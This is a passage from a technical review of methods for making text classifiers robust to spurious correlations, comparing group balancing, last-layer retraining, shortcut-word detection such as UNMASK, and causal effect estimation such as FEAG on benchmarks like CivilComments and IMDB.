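*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) gives the balancing view further support. It investigates why retraining the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy in earlier papers even when the held-out data were no better balanced than the training data. Its first hypothesis was that training squeezes each class's features toward a single point dominated by the majority group, and that fresh data undo the resulting bias. The measurements didn't support this, since the features stayed spread out even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

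They then varied the group ratio, meaning the size of the minority groups relative to the majority groups, from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and the held-out data, while keeping the classes balanced and the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out data had a higher ratio than the training data. On CivilComments, retraining only the last layer at a given ratio gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. Across ratios, the two sets of scores had an average correlation above 0.9.

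Hill and colleagues also explain methods that seem to work without group labels as hidden balancing. AFR, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

β · exp(−γp),

where p is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of held-out examples with that label, and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, a comment with p = 0.2 gets about 16 times the weight of a comment with the same label and p = 0.9. Examples from minority groups tend to have low values of p, so they gain weight as a group. With γ = 0, only the class balancing remains.

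Balance may not explain everything, though. On CivilComments, two combinations of differently balanced training and retraining beat every version of full training by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues think the particular examples used for retraining may matter in such cases.

### Replies from those who favor stronger methods

Balancing the groups requires the same labels as group DRO. The 4.5-point gap between group reweighting and class reweighting on CivilComments depends on knowing which of the 269,038 training comments mention an identity. LaBonte and colleagues concede on their paper's poster that class balancing alone improves worst-group accuracy less than more targeted methods do.

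The class baselines also relied on group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 13.1 points for class reweighting and 24.4 for class subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. LaBonte and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy on the worse of the two classes, which requires no group labels, led to the same 3:1 mixture on CivilComments as choosing by worst-group accuracy. But they chose only among balancing methods and ratios, with the other training settings fixed.

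Another objection to subsampling is that it wastes data. Group subsampling discards 81% of the CivilComments training set, yet it matched methods that used all of it. Idrissi and colleagues infer that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the additional data. The result is as much a reason to doubt the benchmarks as to subsample, since a harder task might well need the discarded comments.

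Koh and colleagues point out that label reweighting leaves a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy, but more elaborate methods leave a similar one. In Liu and colleagues' results, the gap is 20.6 points for label reweighting, 19.0 for group DRO and 21.8 for JTT. Balancing hasn't solved the problem, but the gap is no reason to prefer these alternatives.

The critics have a stronger case on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and the best of the four baselines reached 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this dataset. Negation words appear in only a small share of the sentence pairs, so a classifier must learn other features anyway, and full balancing discards a lot of data to remove a mild correlation. Hill and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always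 the best target.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, collected published CivilComments scores for 13 methods besides group reweighting. Only two score higher than group reweighting's 72.0%. A version of group DRO that infers the groups reaches 72.2%, and their own method, ProME, reaches 78.7% on the 16 WILDS groups. ProME splits the training comments into two halves according to how well each comment's features match its label, then trains the network to perform similarly on both. It saves several versions of the network during training, refits each one's last layer on group-balanced validation data, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

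The 6.7-point lead over group reweighting is hard to dismiss, even though the two scores come from different training setups, but its source is unclear. In a shorter experiment on CivilComments, Wang and colleagues compared four variants of the first stage, including one without the penalty for performing differently on the two halves. Worst-group accuracy differed by 9.98 points among them before the last layer was refitted on balanced data, and by only 0.34 points afterwards.

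## The case for finding shortcut words and removing their influence

Worst-group training and data balancing both start by dividing the texts into groups. Some researchers regard the groups as a stand-in for the real fault. A toxicity classifier flags harmless comments about gay people because the word "gay" raises its score, and low accuracy on that group is only the symptom. On this view, developers should find the words responsible and make the prediction independent of them. If x′ is a copy of text x in which only the shortcut word has changed, the classifier should give both the same output:

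f(x′) = f(x)

JTT and class reweighting don't directly aim to remove the influence of shortcut words. They raise worst-group accuracy on CivilComments mainly by putting more weight on toxic comments, whatever words those comments contain. Removing that influence isn't enough on its own, though, because a classifier that never flags anything isn't influenced by shortcut words either. Developers still need accuracy scores to tell whether a classifier is useful.

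Removing the influence of shortcut words could also require much less labelling. Group DRO needs identity labels for every training comment, while a list of suspicious words may have only a few hundred entries, which one person can read and correct. The list is hard to draw up because the words that best predict a label include both shortcuts, such as "spielberg", and real signs of sentiment, such as "masterpiece".

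### Looking for natural substitutes

Wang and Culotta's two labellers marked words as genuine or spurious. Wang and Culotta then used those labels to train a second, much smaller classifier, which sorts words nobody has labelled.

Wang and Culotta test whether a word affects the label using matching, a technique from causal inference. They look for substitutes that already exist in the data, which avoids having to replace the word in many sentences and ask people to label the results. For each sentence that contains the word, they take up to five words on either side, use BERT to turn this context into a list of numbers, and find the sentence without the word whose context is most similar. For "refreshing", the phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, pairs with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. For "Spielberg", a positive phrase about his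 direction pairs with another positive phrase about the direction of somebody called Kevin.

The average difference between the labels estimates the word's effect:

τ = (1/N) · Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here s is one of the N sentences that contain the word, s* is its match, and y is 1 for a positive sentence and −1 for a negative one. If "refreshing" appears in ten positive sentences and eight of their matches are negative, its effect is 16/10 = 1.6. If "spielberg" also appears in ten positive sentences but only one match is negative, its effect is 2/10 = 0.2.

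Real data rarely separate the words so clearly. A close match may not exist, and several genuine and spurious words in the film data had similar estimated effects. Wang and Culotta therefore gave their word classifier more features, including how similar the matches were, the effect among the five closest matches, and the word's weight in the original classifier. Genuine words tended to have closer matches, and in the film data the average similarity carried more weight (1.3) than the estimated effect (0.8). Grammar may partly explain the closer matches, since adjectives such as "refreshing" often occur in stock phrases, which are easy to match, while names appear in more varied contexts.

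They tested the word classifier on film sentences, reviews of Kindle books, online comments and tweets. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one, ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. When it was trained on words from one dataset and applied to another with the same task, its AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74, so a developer might not need to label new words for each dataset. But at an AUC of 0.75, it ranks one pair in four in the wrong order. For example, it classified "parasites" as spurious in toxic comments, though the human labellers considered it genuine.

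### What happens when the words are gone

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. In the minority group, where the spurious word points to the wrong sentiment, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film sentences and up to 30 for Kindle reviews. In the majority group, AUC fell by about 20 points in both datasets. Because the majority group was larger, combined performance on the two groups gradually declined.

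A spurious word helps a classifier whenever its correlation holds, so removing the word's influence is expected to lower accuracy on those texts. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the correlation will fail in future texts, which can't be determined from the training data.

The toxicity results are weaker evidence than the sentiment results, though they look just as good, with accuracy on the minority groups up by as much as 20 points for comments and 30 for tweets. Wang and Culotta only considered words associated with toxicity, so every sentence in these minority groups is non-toxic. Removing words that push the score toward "toxic" tends to make the classifier flag fewer of these sentences, which raises accuracy even if the classifier is no better at recognizing abuse. The sentiment groups contain both labels, and their AUC rises only if the classifier gets better at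 ranking positive sentences above negative ones.

A dictionary of nearly 8,000 positive and negative words worked less well than the word classifier. It omits words that matter in a particular setting, such as "typo" in a book review. It also gives each word a fixed sentiment, even though "joke" is praise in a remark about someone's humor and an insult in "this movie is a joke".

Deleting words is easy in Wang and Culotta's classifier, which adds up one weight per word. BERT and its successors instead compute a representation of each word from the whole text, and a shortcut word's influence can spread through millions of parameters.

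### How an ordinary word comes to resemble an insult

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) was an early attempt to find the influence of shortcut words inside a pretrained model. A language model represents each word as a vector, and words with similar vectors are neighbors. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the neighbors of "people" initially included "women", "citizens" and "group". After the model was trained on CivilComments data filtered so that "people" correlated with the toxic label, the neighbors included "idiots", "stupidity" and "coward".

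The paper measures the change by comparing the classifier's predictions for a word's 100 nearest neighbors before and after training. The resulting spurious score for "people" was 28.7 after training on the filtered comments, but 2.8 after training on comments without the planted correlation. In a similar test on product reviews, "movie" scored 67.4 when the experimenters tied it to negative reviews, while the untouched word "film" scored 0.03.

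The proposed remedy is a regularizer that penalizes changes to the language model's original parameters. The reasoning is that a model that wasn't trained on the toxicity labels can't have learned their spurious correlations. On test comments that contained "people" without the planted correlation, ordinary training gave 50.3% accuracy, no better than guessing. The regularizer raised it to 80.9%, close to the 82.2% of a model trained on unbiased comments. Retraining only the last layer on unbiased comments reached 78.0% at best.

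That last figure seems to conflict with the finding by Izmailov and colleagues that standard training already produces good features. However, the planted correlation was extreme, and weaker ones may damage the features less. Even so, the same analysis found "gay" and "black" among offensive words after training on comments with no planted link. The analysis was less reliable at detecting unknown shortcuts. Human judges agreed that only five of its top ten words in the comment data were spurious, including "Canada".

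### UNMASK, step by step

Single words can't express every shortcut. A classifier might react to a comment that says "you" many times, or to any name from a long list of ethnic groups. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, uses a language model to propose such patterns and then tests them in stages. On CivilComments it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 comments, without their labels. It suggests patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task, and writes each one as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any comment.
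2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. Discarding duplicates and failures reduces 1,695 suggestions to 223.
3. A statistical test looks for a correlation between each pattern and each label, and the survivors must pass again on comments held back for the purpose. UNMASK keeps the ten best.
4. A first check of the trained classifier uses comments whose label contradicts the pattern, such as non-toxic comments with a pattern that suggests toxicity. The classifier must choose the wrong label more often here than on similar comments without the pattern.
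5. GPT-4o edits comments to remove the pattern while keeping their label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, and by more than three percentage points, UNMASK counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses.
6. The code for each confirmed pattern then sorts the training comments into groups, and the last layer is ready for retraining on equal numbers from each.

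The third step uses Fisher's exact test, which starts from a table of four counts. In the invented collection of 1,000 comments, 40 comments with an identity term were toxic and 60 were not, while 100 without one were toxic and 800 were not. The odds of toxicity are therefore (40/60)/(100/800) = 5.3 times as high with a term. Fisher's test gives the probability of a table at least this uneven if the term and the label were unrelated. UNMASK requires this probability to be small, and it also requires an odds ratio of at least 1.5 because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large sample.

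Testing many patterns also risks false discoveries. With 223 patterns and two labels there are 446 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 22 would pass by chance even if no pattern had any link to toxicity. UNMASK therefore tightens the threshold to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the tests that pass, and the second test on held-back comments removes more false discoveries.

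UNMASK determines whether a correlation is spurious only in its first step, when GPT-4o classifies what "shouldn't matter". Wang and Culotta had two people make this judgment, and GPT-4o's answers need the same scrutiny as theirs.

### What UNMASK found in the comments

All ten patterns passed the editing test on both BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows how far BERT's probability of "toxic" fell, in percentage points, when GPT-4o removed each one:

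| Pattern | WILDS identities it covers | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | Black, White, Christian, Muslim | 52.1 |
| Terms for racism or supremacy | Black, White | 49.5 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | LGBTQ | 49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | Black, White | 48.5 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | Black, White | 46.3 |
| Religious keywords | Christian, Muslim, other religions | 43.0 |
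| Social issues such as racism and sexism | none | 48.3 |
| Frequent use of "you" | none | 39.7 |
| Interjections | none | 24.3 |
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | none | 66.8 |

Without using any identity labels, UNMASK recovered six of the eight identities in the WILDS evaluation, missing "male" and "female". Comments that mention men or women are toxic only slightly more often than average, so a filter that keeps the ten strongest patterns could easily omit both identities.

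The falls of 43 to 52 points for identity patterns probably overstate the influence of a single word. When a comment matched several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together. For example, if a comment called a religious group stupid, the edit could remove both the group and the insult, and the whole fall would count toward each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe the figures as upper bounds. In a stricter test, which removed one pattern and left the others, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT, but the other nine patterns did.

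The edits may also make the comments less abusive. A human reviewer checked 50 edited comments and found that 49 had kept their label, but a comment can become much milder and still count as toxic. Some of the fall in BERT's score could therefore be a correct response to milder text.

The derogatory terms are a clearer problem. Jigsaw asked its raters to look for rude and disrespectful comments, which include calling someone an idiot. UNMASK still lists this pattern as spurious, and the pattern produced the largest fall of the ten.

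### Comparison with simple word counts

Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer, using the nine patterns that passed the stricter test. Worst-group accuracy on the 16 WILDS groups rose from 58.97% to 71.84%. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 55.66% to 72.12% with all ten patterns. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% by retraining BERT's last layer with human identity labels, so the automatically generated groups worked about as well as the human labels.

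A cheaper way to find suspicious words is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label))]

In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, "gay" was six times as frequent in toxic comments as in all comments, so its PMI with "toxic" was log 6, or about 1.8. Ravuru and Srivastava formed groups from the ten words with the highest PMI in CivilComments and retrained the last layer in the same way. They also tried words chosen by PMI that had passed UNMASK's statistical tests, and untested patterns from a language model.

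| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 58.97% | 1.32 | 92.59% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.80% | 6.91 | 90.44% |
| Language model's patterns, untested | 65.10% | 4.21 | 89.71% |
| PMI words that passed the tests | 68.19% | 0.85 | 90.51% |
| UNMASK | 71.84% | 1.94 | 90.99% |

The statistical tests raised the score of the PMI words by more than three points and made it vary far less from run to run. UNMASK scored another 3.65 points higher, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to patterns that no single word can capture.

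Part of UNMASK's gain of nearly 13 points probably comes from label balancing. The unfiltered PMI list raised average worst-group accuracy almost six points above standard training, even though all ten of its words are insults and it covers none of the eight identities. Groups built around insults can hardly train a classifier to ignore identity terms, but they do contain equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Balancing the labels alone lifted Koh and colleagues' DistilBERT to 69.2%, and none of the alternatives in the table isolates that effect.

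It is also unclear why retraining on the training comments worked so well. UNMASK scores about 14 points higher than the earlier variant of last-layer retraining that also reused training data.

UNMASK's patterns don't help every method equally. Product of experts, for instance, trains a simple model on the suspicious patterns alone and combines it with the main classifier, so that the main classifier relies less on them. With this method, worst-group accuracy was 65.96% using UNMASK's patterns, lower than the 69.34% using plain PMI words.

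### Selecting features inside the network

Another approach looks for shortcuts in the network's features instead of using a list of words. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) proposes one such method, CCR. It first trains BERT with a penalty on correlations between features (128 on CivilComments), so that each one carries separate information. It then freezes the features and retrains the last layer to favor those that are both necessary and sufficient for the correct label.

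A feature has both properties if the prediction is right with it and wrong without it. CCR checks this by setting one feature at a time to zero. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is hard to compute exactly, but causal theory supplies a minimum:

PNS ≥ max[0, P(correct with the feature) − P(correct without it)]

If the probability of the correct label is 0.9 with the feature and 0.3 without it, the PNS is at least 0.6. If it is 0.9 either way, the minimum is zero. (The published formula subtracts the probability of a wrong label in the second term. This looks like a slip, since it would give the useless feature a minimum of 0.8.)

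Despite its causal vocabulary, this calculation measures what the classifier uses, which may differ from what makes a comment toxic. If a feature encodes "mentions Muslims" and the classifier relies on it to flag toxic comments about Muslims, the feature will look necessary for those predictions. To counter this, CCR groups the training examples by label and by whether the first model classified them correctly, then gives more weight to examples from small groups. This is meant to stop shortcut features from looking useful on the first model's mistakes.

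CCR raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 57.4% to 70.7%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.0%. Zhou and Zhu compare the worst-group result with 69.3% for JTT and 69.9% for group DRO. Because the CCR score comes from a single training run, such small differences are weak evidence that CCR is better. The paper also describes the data as four groups, so it may not have scored CCR on the 16 groups used for JTT and group DRO.

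We also don't know how much feature selection contributed on CivilComments, because Zhou and Zhu tested the parts of the method separately only on another dataset, of restaurant and business reviews. On that dataset, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%. Feature selection alone raised it to 85.8%, reweighting alone to 85.7%, and separating the features to 86.6%. All three together raised it to 88.7%. Reweighting may matter more on CivilComments, because it also helps to balance the labels there.

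Projection is a blunter way to treat the features. If v is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction along which comments with an identity term differ from those without one, then

h′ = h − (h · v)v

removes that direction from a comment's feature vector h. With h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0), so any last layer that uses h′ has lost the second number. Projection thus deletes information that last-layer retraining would only reweight.

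Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE, a refined form of projection, to erase the directions that belong to UNMASK's patterns. BERT's worst-group accuracy was then 65.4%, better than with standard training but more than six points below last-layer retraining with the same patterns. One likely reason for the gap is that projection doesn't correct for the scarcity of toxic comments. Projection can also delete too much. When they erased the directions for words of praise and criticism from a film-review classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%.

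### Correcting a classifier already in use

A website that buys a toxicity classifier from another company may have neither the training data nor the means to retrain the model. Two methods from 2026 are meant for this situation.

*Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Shortcut Guardrail. It starts with gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if each word's representation changed slightly. Li and colleagues find that this highlights the shortcut words in a biased model. The method then adds a small trainable module without changing the model's original parameters. The module learns to keep a text's representation stable when individual words are masked, so that no single word can decide the prediction. Li and colleagues report better performance on sentiment, toxicity and sentence-pair tasks when the correlations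 in the test data differ from those in training.

Whether a short comment is abusive may depend on one word, though. In "you are an idiot", attribution should highlight "idiot", and a classifier whose answer stays the same when that word is removed is not using the only evidence of abuse. So the method needs attribution to highlight shortcut words more strongly than words that are real evidence, which is plausible in a badly biased model but less so in a mildly biased one.

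The second method works entirely outside the classifier. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, have another language model write a copy of the text for every possible value of the shortcut. The classifier scores all the copies, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

f(x) = Σ w_s · M(x_s)

M is the original classifier, x_s is the copy of the text with shortcut value s, and the weights w_s add up to 1. If the weights don't depend on the original text's shortcut value, the prediction doesn't either.

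Matton and colleagues show what the averaging does under a simple model of the data, in which the rest of the text is independent of the shortcut once the label is known. The classifier's log-odds then equal the correct log-odds plus a constant for each shortcut value:

λ(s) = log [P(s | toxic) / P(s | non-toxic)]

In the invented collection, 40 of the 140 toxic comments contain an identity term, as do 60 of the 860 non-toxic ones, so λ is about 1.41 with a term and −0.26 without. If a comment's content alone warrants a 10% chance of being toxic, the classifier gives it 31% with a term and 8% without. Averaging the predictions for the two copies equally gives about 20%, whether or not the original comment contains a term.

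That 20% is still too high. Equal weights put comments in the right order but distort the probabilities, so a site would have to adjust its threshold. The ideal weight for each copy is the probability of its shortcut value given the rest of the text. Here that is about 9% for the copy with a term and 91% for the copy without, which brings the average back to 10%. Those weights depend on the training data, which the user doesn't have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the language model assigns to each copy, and use equal weights when checks suggest the estimate is unreliable.

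They tested the method on two other tasks, grading mathematical solutions and telling attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. For the biographies, they fine-tuned six language models on data in which gender was strongly correlated with occupation, then reversed the correlation in the test data. The average AUC was 0.27 without correction, much worse than guessing. With correction it was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for models trained on balanced data. On the mathematics task, where the shortcut was a user's stated opinion of the solution, correction raised the AUC from 0.06 to 0.73.

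Identity terms in online comments would be harder to swap than pronouns and first names in a biography, which can change without affecting the person's job. If an editor replaces "gay" with "Christian" in "gay couples couldn't marry here until 2015", the sentence becomes false. Harmless comments about different religions also discuss different topics, which breaks the assumption that only the label connects the shortcut to the rest of the text. The method also requires a known shortcut and an edited copy of each comment for every other identity.

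### Shortcuts that no word list contains

The main objection to this approach is that a classifier can learn misleading correlations with features other than individual words. It might label any comment about immigration as toxic, or anything written in capital letters and short sentences. Removing the influence of "Muslim" and "black" from such a classifier may leave these other correlations untouched.

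Ravuru and Srivastava accept the point for topic and style in general. UNMASK finds only patterns that a line of code can test for, and no simple test can tell whether a comment is sarcastic or what it is about. But the code can test for more than vocabulary. In data on which chatbot answers people preferred, UNMASK found that in one category, answers of more than 300 words were far more likely to be rejected. A test for capital letters would be just as easy to write.

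Zhou and Zhu can give a stronger reply, because CCR doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. In their review data, most negative reviews imitated Hemingway's style and most positive ones Shakespeare's, and CCR raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 88.7%. On beer reviews, where the shortcut was whether the writer also discussed the beer's appearance or its aroma, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.0% to 93.0%. The correlations are artificial and the gains are modest, from a high starting point, but they show that the approach can work on shortcuts other than single words. The drawback is that people can't review a list of 128 unnamed features and object to one of them.

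Partial lists may even do harm. When a model has several shortcuts available, weakening some can make it rely more on the rest. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) acknowledges this problem with its own method for steering models away from marked features, but argues that the trouble lies mainly in identifying the shortcuts and that the method works once they are correctly identified. That may be true, but identification is the step with the weakest evidence. Wang and Culotta's classifier often ranks a genuine word as more suspicious than a spurious one, neighborhood analysis was wrong on half of its top ten words, and UNMASK missed two of the eight identities.

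A list of shortcut words can also be too broad. Because UNMASK treats derogatory terms as a shortcut, it builds groups in which exactly half the comments are toxic, whether or not they contain words like "idiot". Insults don't help predict the label in those groups, so retraining on them can lead the layer to discount insults.

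## The case for keeping the part of a word's effect that is real

A word's correlation with the label can be partly accidental and partly real. Insults, for example, are real evidence of abuse, and a classifier that discounts them loses that evidence. Some researchers therefore conclude that removing a word's influence entirely is often the wrong goal, and that a classifier should unlearn only the accidental part.

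Bansal and Sharma illustrate this with two film reviews that each contain a high rating. One is negative overall, so the rating can mislead a classifier. The other is ambiguous, and its "8/10" helps show what the reviewer thought. Suppose that "8/10" multiplies the odds of a positive review by nine. If the rest of the text suggests a 50% chance that the review is positive, the rating raises it to 90%, but it raises a 1% chance to only 8%. A classifier that gave the rating this much weight would use it and still get both reviews right.

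### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, sort features by two probabilities, one of necessity (PN) and one of sufficiency (PS):

PN = P(the label would change if the feature were replaced | feature present, label y)

PS = P(the label would become y if the feature were added | feature absent, label not y)

Zhou and Zhu's method, CCR, applies similar ideas to a classifier's predictions. Here both probabilities concern the correct label, whatever any classifier does.

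A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency, because neither replacing "Spielberg" in a review nor adding it changes the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to a sentence doesn't reliably create a contradiction, because the effect depends on the other words. "The movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency, since adding it to a neutral review would probably make the review positive.

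Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency. This makes both "Spielberg" and "not" spurious, although a perfect reader would ignore only "Spielberg". They argue that many features studied in language tasks are, like "not", ones that such a reader would use.

Both probabilities also depend on the context. "Titanic" is usually irrelevant to a review's sentiment, but the sentiment of "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" depends entirely on it. The effect of a rating probably also varies with context. Changing "8/10" to "3/10" could reverse the label of an ambiguous review but not of a clear one.

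Equal accuracy across groups is a reasonable debiasing goal for an irrelevant feature, but not always for a necessary one. Joshi and colleagues compared the two kinds in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The irrelevant feature was a "!!" that they added themselves. The other was word overlap between the two sentences, which is necessary in many pairs because changing a shared word often changes the label. They balanced the labels so that neither feature predicted the answer, then trained RoBERTa on pairs with a feature and tested it on pairs without it, or the reverse. Accuracy was similar either way for "!!", but a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, which require different knowledge.

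They also erased each feature from the model's internal representation by repeated projection. Erasing "!!" barely affected accuracy on the minority group, but erasing overlap lowered it sharply. A necessary word combines with others, as in "not good", so removing it destroys the combination.

Developers can't tell from the categories how to train a classifier, and measuring PN and PS is laborious because people have to judge the altered texts. Common sense is enough to categorize mentions of film directors, but it may not be enough for ratings.

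### Should any single word predict the label?

A much stricter position comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, a paper with the same first author as the contrast-set study. It argues that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. With two labels, an ideal dataset would satisfy

P(y | word) = 1/2

for every word, including "amazing". The reasoning is that a competent reader knows "amazing" can appear in a negated, sarcastic or otherwise negative sentence, and so wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

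Real data rarely meet this standard. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who thinks of sentences at random and discards some that feel wrong. If the writer discards negative sentences containing "amazing" with probability r, the positive share of the remaining sentences with that word is 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, that is 67%. Their statistical test flags a word when its share for one label exceeds

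1/2 + z/(2√n),

where n is the number of times the word appears and z sets the strictness. With z = 5, a word that appears 100 times must exceed 75%, but one that appears 10,000 times need only exceed 52.5%. In a large dataset, even slight habits of word choice count as artifacts.

Editing the texts doesn't necessarily make individual words less predictive of the label. Gardner and colleagues found that words predicted the label about as well in the experts' edited IMDB reviews as in the originals. According to their theory, which rests on strong independence assumptions, editing works only if about half the edits change the label, and every IMDB edit changed it. Mixing originals with edits balances the words that editors leave unchanged across the labels, but not a word such as "amazing", which editors add to positive versions and delete from negative ones.

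Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can correlate with sentiment without affecting it. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might well dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as a complaint.

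A word can also affect the label without predicting it. In Eisenstein's model, sentences consist of a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For "delicious" to carry no information, negative reviewers would have to write "wasn't delicious" as often as positive reviewers write "was delicious". Even then, changing the adjective in a given sentence would reverse its meaning. The harmful correlations therefore can't be identified from word counts without knowledge of the task.

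*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing single words may remove both too little and too much. If "very good" and "not bad" are labeled positive in the training data, and "very bad" and "not good" negative, every word appears equally often under both labels. Yet a classifier can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the word pairs too would leave nothing to learn from these examples. Schwartz and Stanovsky also value the default meanings that balancing removes, because readers rely on them when there is little context, and the same argument supports keeping the effect of "8/10" in an ambiguous review.

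The disagreement is partly about the goal. Gardner and colleagues concede that relying on "amazing" is useful if one only wants to classify film reviews accurately. They want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, and relying on the word interferes with that test. People who run a website that sorts reviews or moderates comments mostly want accurate decisions, so Gardner and colleagues' standard is a poor guide to what the site's classifier should ignore.

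### Estimating a word's effect

If a classifier should keep the real part of a word's effect, someone has to measure it. Bansal and Sharma's method, Feature Effect Augmentation or FEAG, starts by estimating the average treatment effect. This is a term from causal inference for the average change in the label when one feature changes and everything else stays the same:

ATE = average over texts of [P(Y = 1 | X, feature added) − P(Y = 1 | X, feature removed)]

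Here X is the rest of the text. The direct way to estimate the effect is to train a classifier g and average the difference in its output on each text with and without the feature. But if g overweights the feature, the estimate will be too high by the same amount.

An invented set of 1,000 reviews shows how to correct this. Half have an enthusiastic text and half a hostile one. The rating "8/10" appears in 90% of the enthusiastic reviews and 10% of the hostile ones, and it truly raises the chance of a positive label by 10 points. A lazy classifier looks only at the rating:

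| Text | "8/10" | Reviews | Actually positive | Classifier's prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | yes | 450 | 90% | 83% | 1.11 |
| Enthusiastic | no | 50 | 80% | 17% | −10 |
| Hostile | yes | 50 | 20% | 83% | 10 |
| Hostile | no | 450 | 10% | 17% | −1.11 |

The direct estimate is 83 − 17 = 66 points, far above the true 10. The doubly robust estimate adds a correction, the average of weight × (actual label − prediction). The weight is 1/P for a review with the rating and −1/(1 − P) for one without, where P is the probability that a review of that kind contains the rating. Exceptions therefore count nine times as much as ordinary cases. The correction is −56 points, which brings the estimate to 10.

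"Doubly robust" means the estimate is right if either the classifier or the weights are right. But the weights become unstable when exceptions are very rare. If only 1% of hostile reviews contained the rating, each of those reviews would have a weight of 100, and a small error in P would change the result greatly.

Bansal and Sharma therefore estimate the weights without first estimating P. A result known as the Riesz representation theorem guarantees that a suitable weight function α exists, and a network can learn it by minimizing the average of

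α(text)² − 2[α(X, feature added) − α(X, feature removed)].

For the enthusiastic reviews in the table, the minimum is at 1.11 with the rating and −10 without it, which are the same weights as before. The network never has to divide by a tiny estimated probability.

They checked this on CivilComments with an artificial marker whose true effect is known. When that effect was 50 points and only 1% of cases were exceptions, BERT's direct estimate was off by 20.4 points, its estimate based on P by 47.3 and its Riesz estimate by 1.4. With DistilBERT, the Riesz estimate was off by 15.6 points, hardly better than the direct estimate's 17.0. On the real IMDB ratings, BERT's direct estimate was 71.9 points and its Riesz estimate was 52.5.

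FEAG then teaches the classifier the estimated effect:

1. Copy each training text with the feature added if it was absent, or removed if it was present.
2. Change the labels of some copies, so that changing the feature changes the label by the estimated amount on average.
3. Train on the originals and the copies together, giving each copy a tenth of an original's weight.

On IMDB, about 90% of reviews without the high-rating marker are negative. When FEAG adds the marker to those negative reviews, it has to relabel about 58% of them as positive (0.525/0.9) to produce an effect of 52.5 points.

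FEAG picks the copies to relabel at random. A copy of a review that calls the film unwatchable is as likely to become "positive" as a copy of one that barely expresses an opinion. This fits poorly with the original argument that a rating should settle ambiguous reviews and not affect clear ones. FEAG aims for the right average effect but doesn't teach the classifier when to use the rating.

### Scores on the four groups

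Bansal and Sharma tested FEAG on their four IMDB rating groups and on four CivilComments groups, defined by the label and whether the comment contains the word "kill". The worst-group figures below come from the accuracies they report for each group, averaged over three runs of BERT.

| Method | IMDB: worst group | IMDB: average group | IMDB: total | "Kill": worst group | "Kill": total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
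| Standard training | 5.8% | 56.3% | 89.0% | 5.8% | 79.4% |
| Focal loss, no feature labels | 7.4% | 60.9% | 88.7% | 3.6% | 78.9% |
| Focal loss | 9.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% | 9.4% | 76.5% |
| Product of experts | 14.3% | 59.1% | 89.3% | 10.1% | 79.3% |
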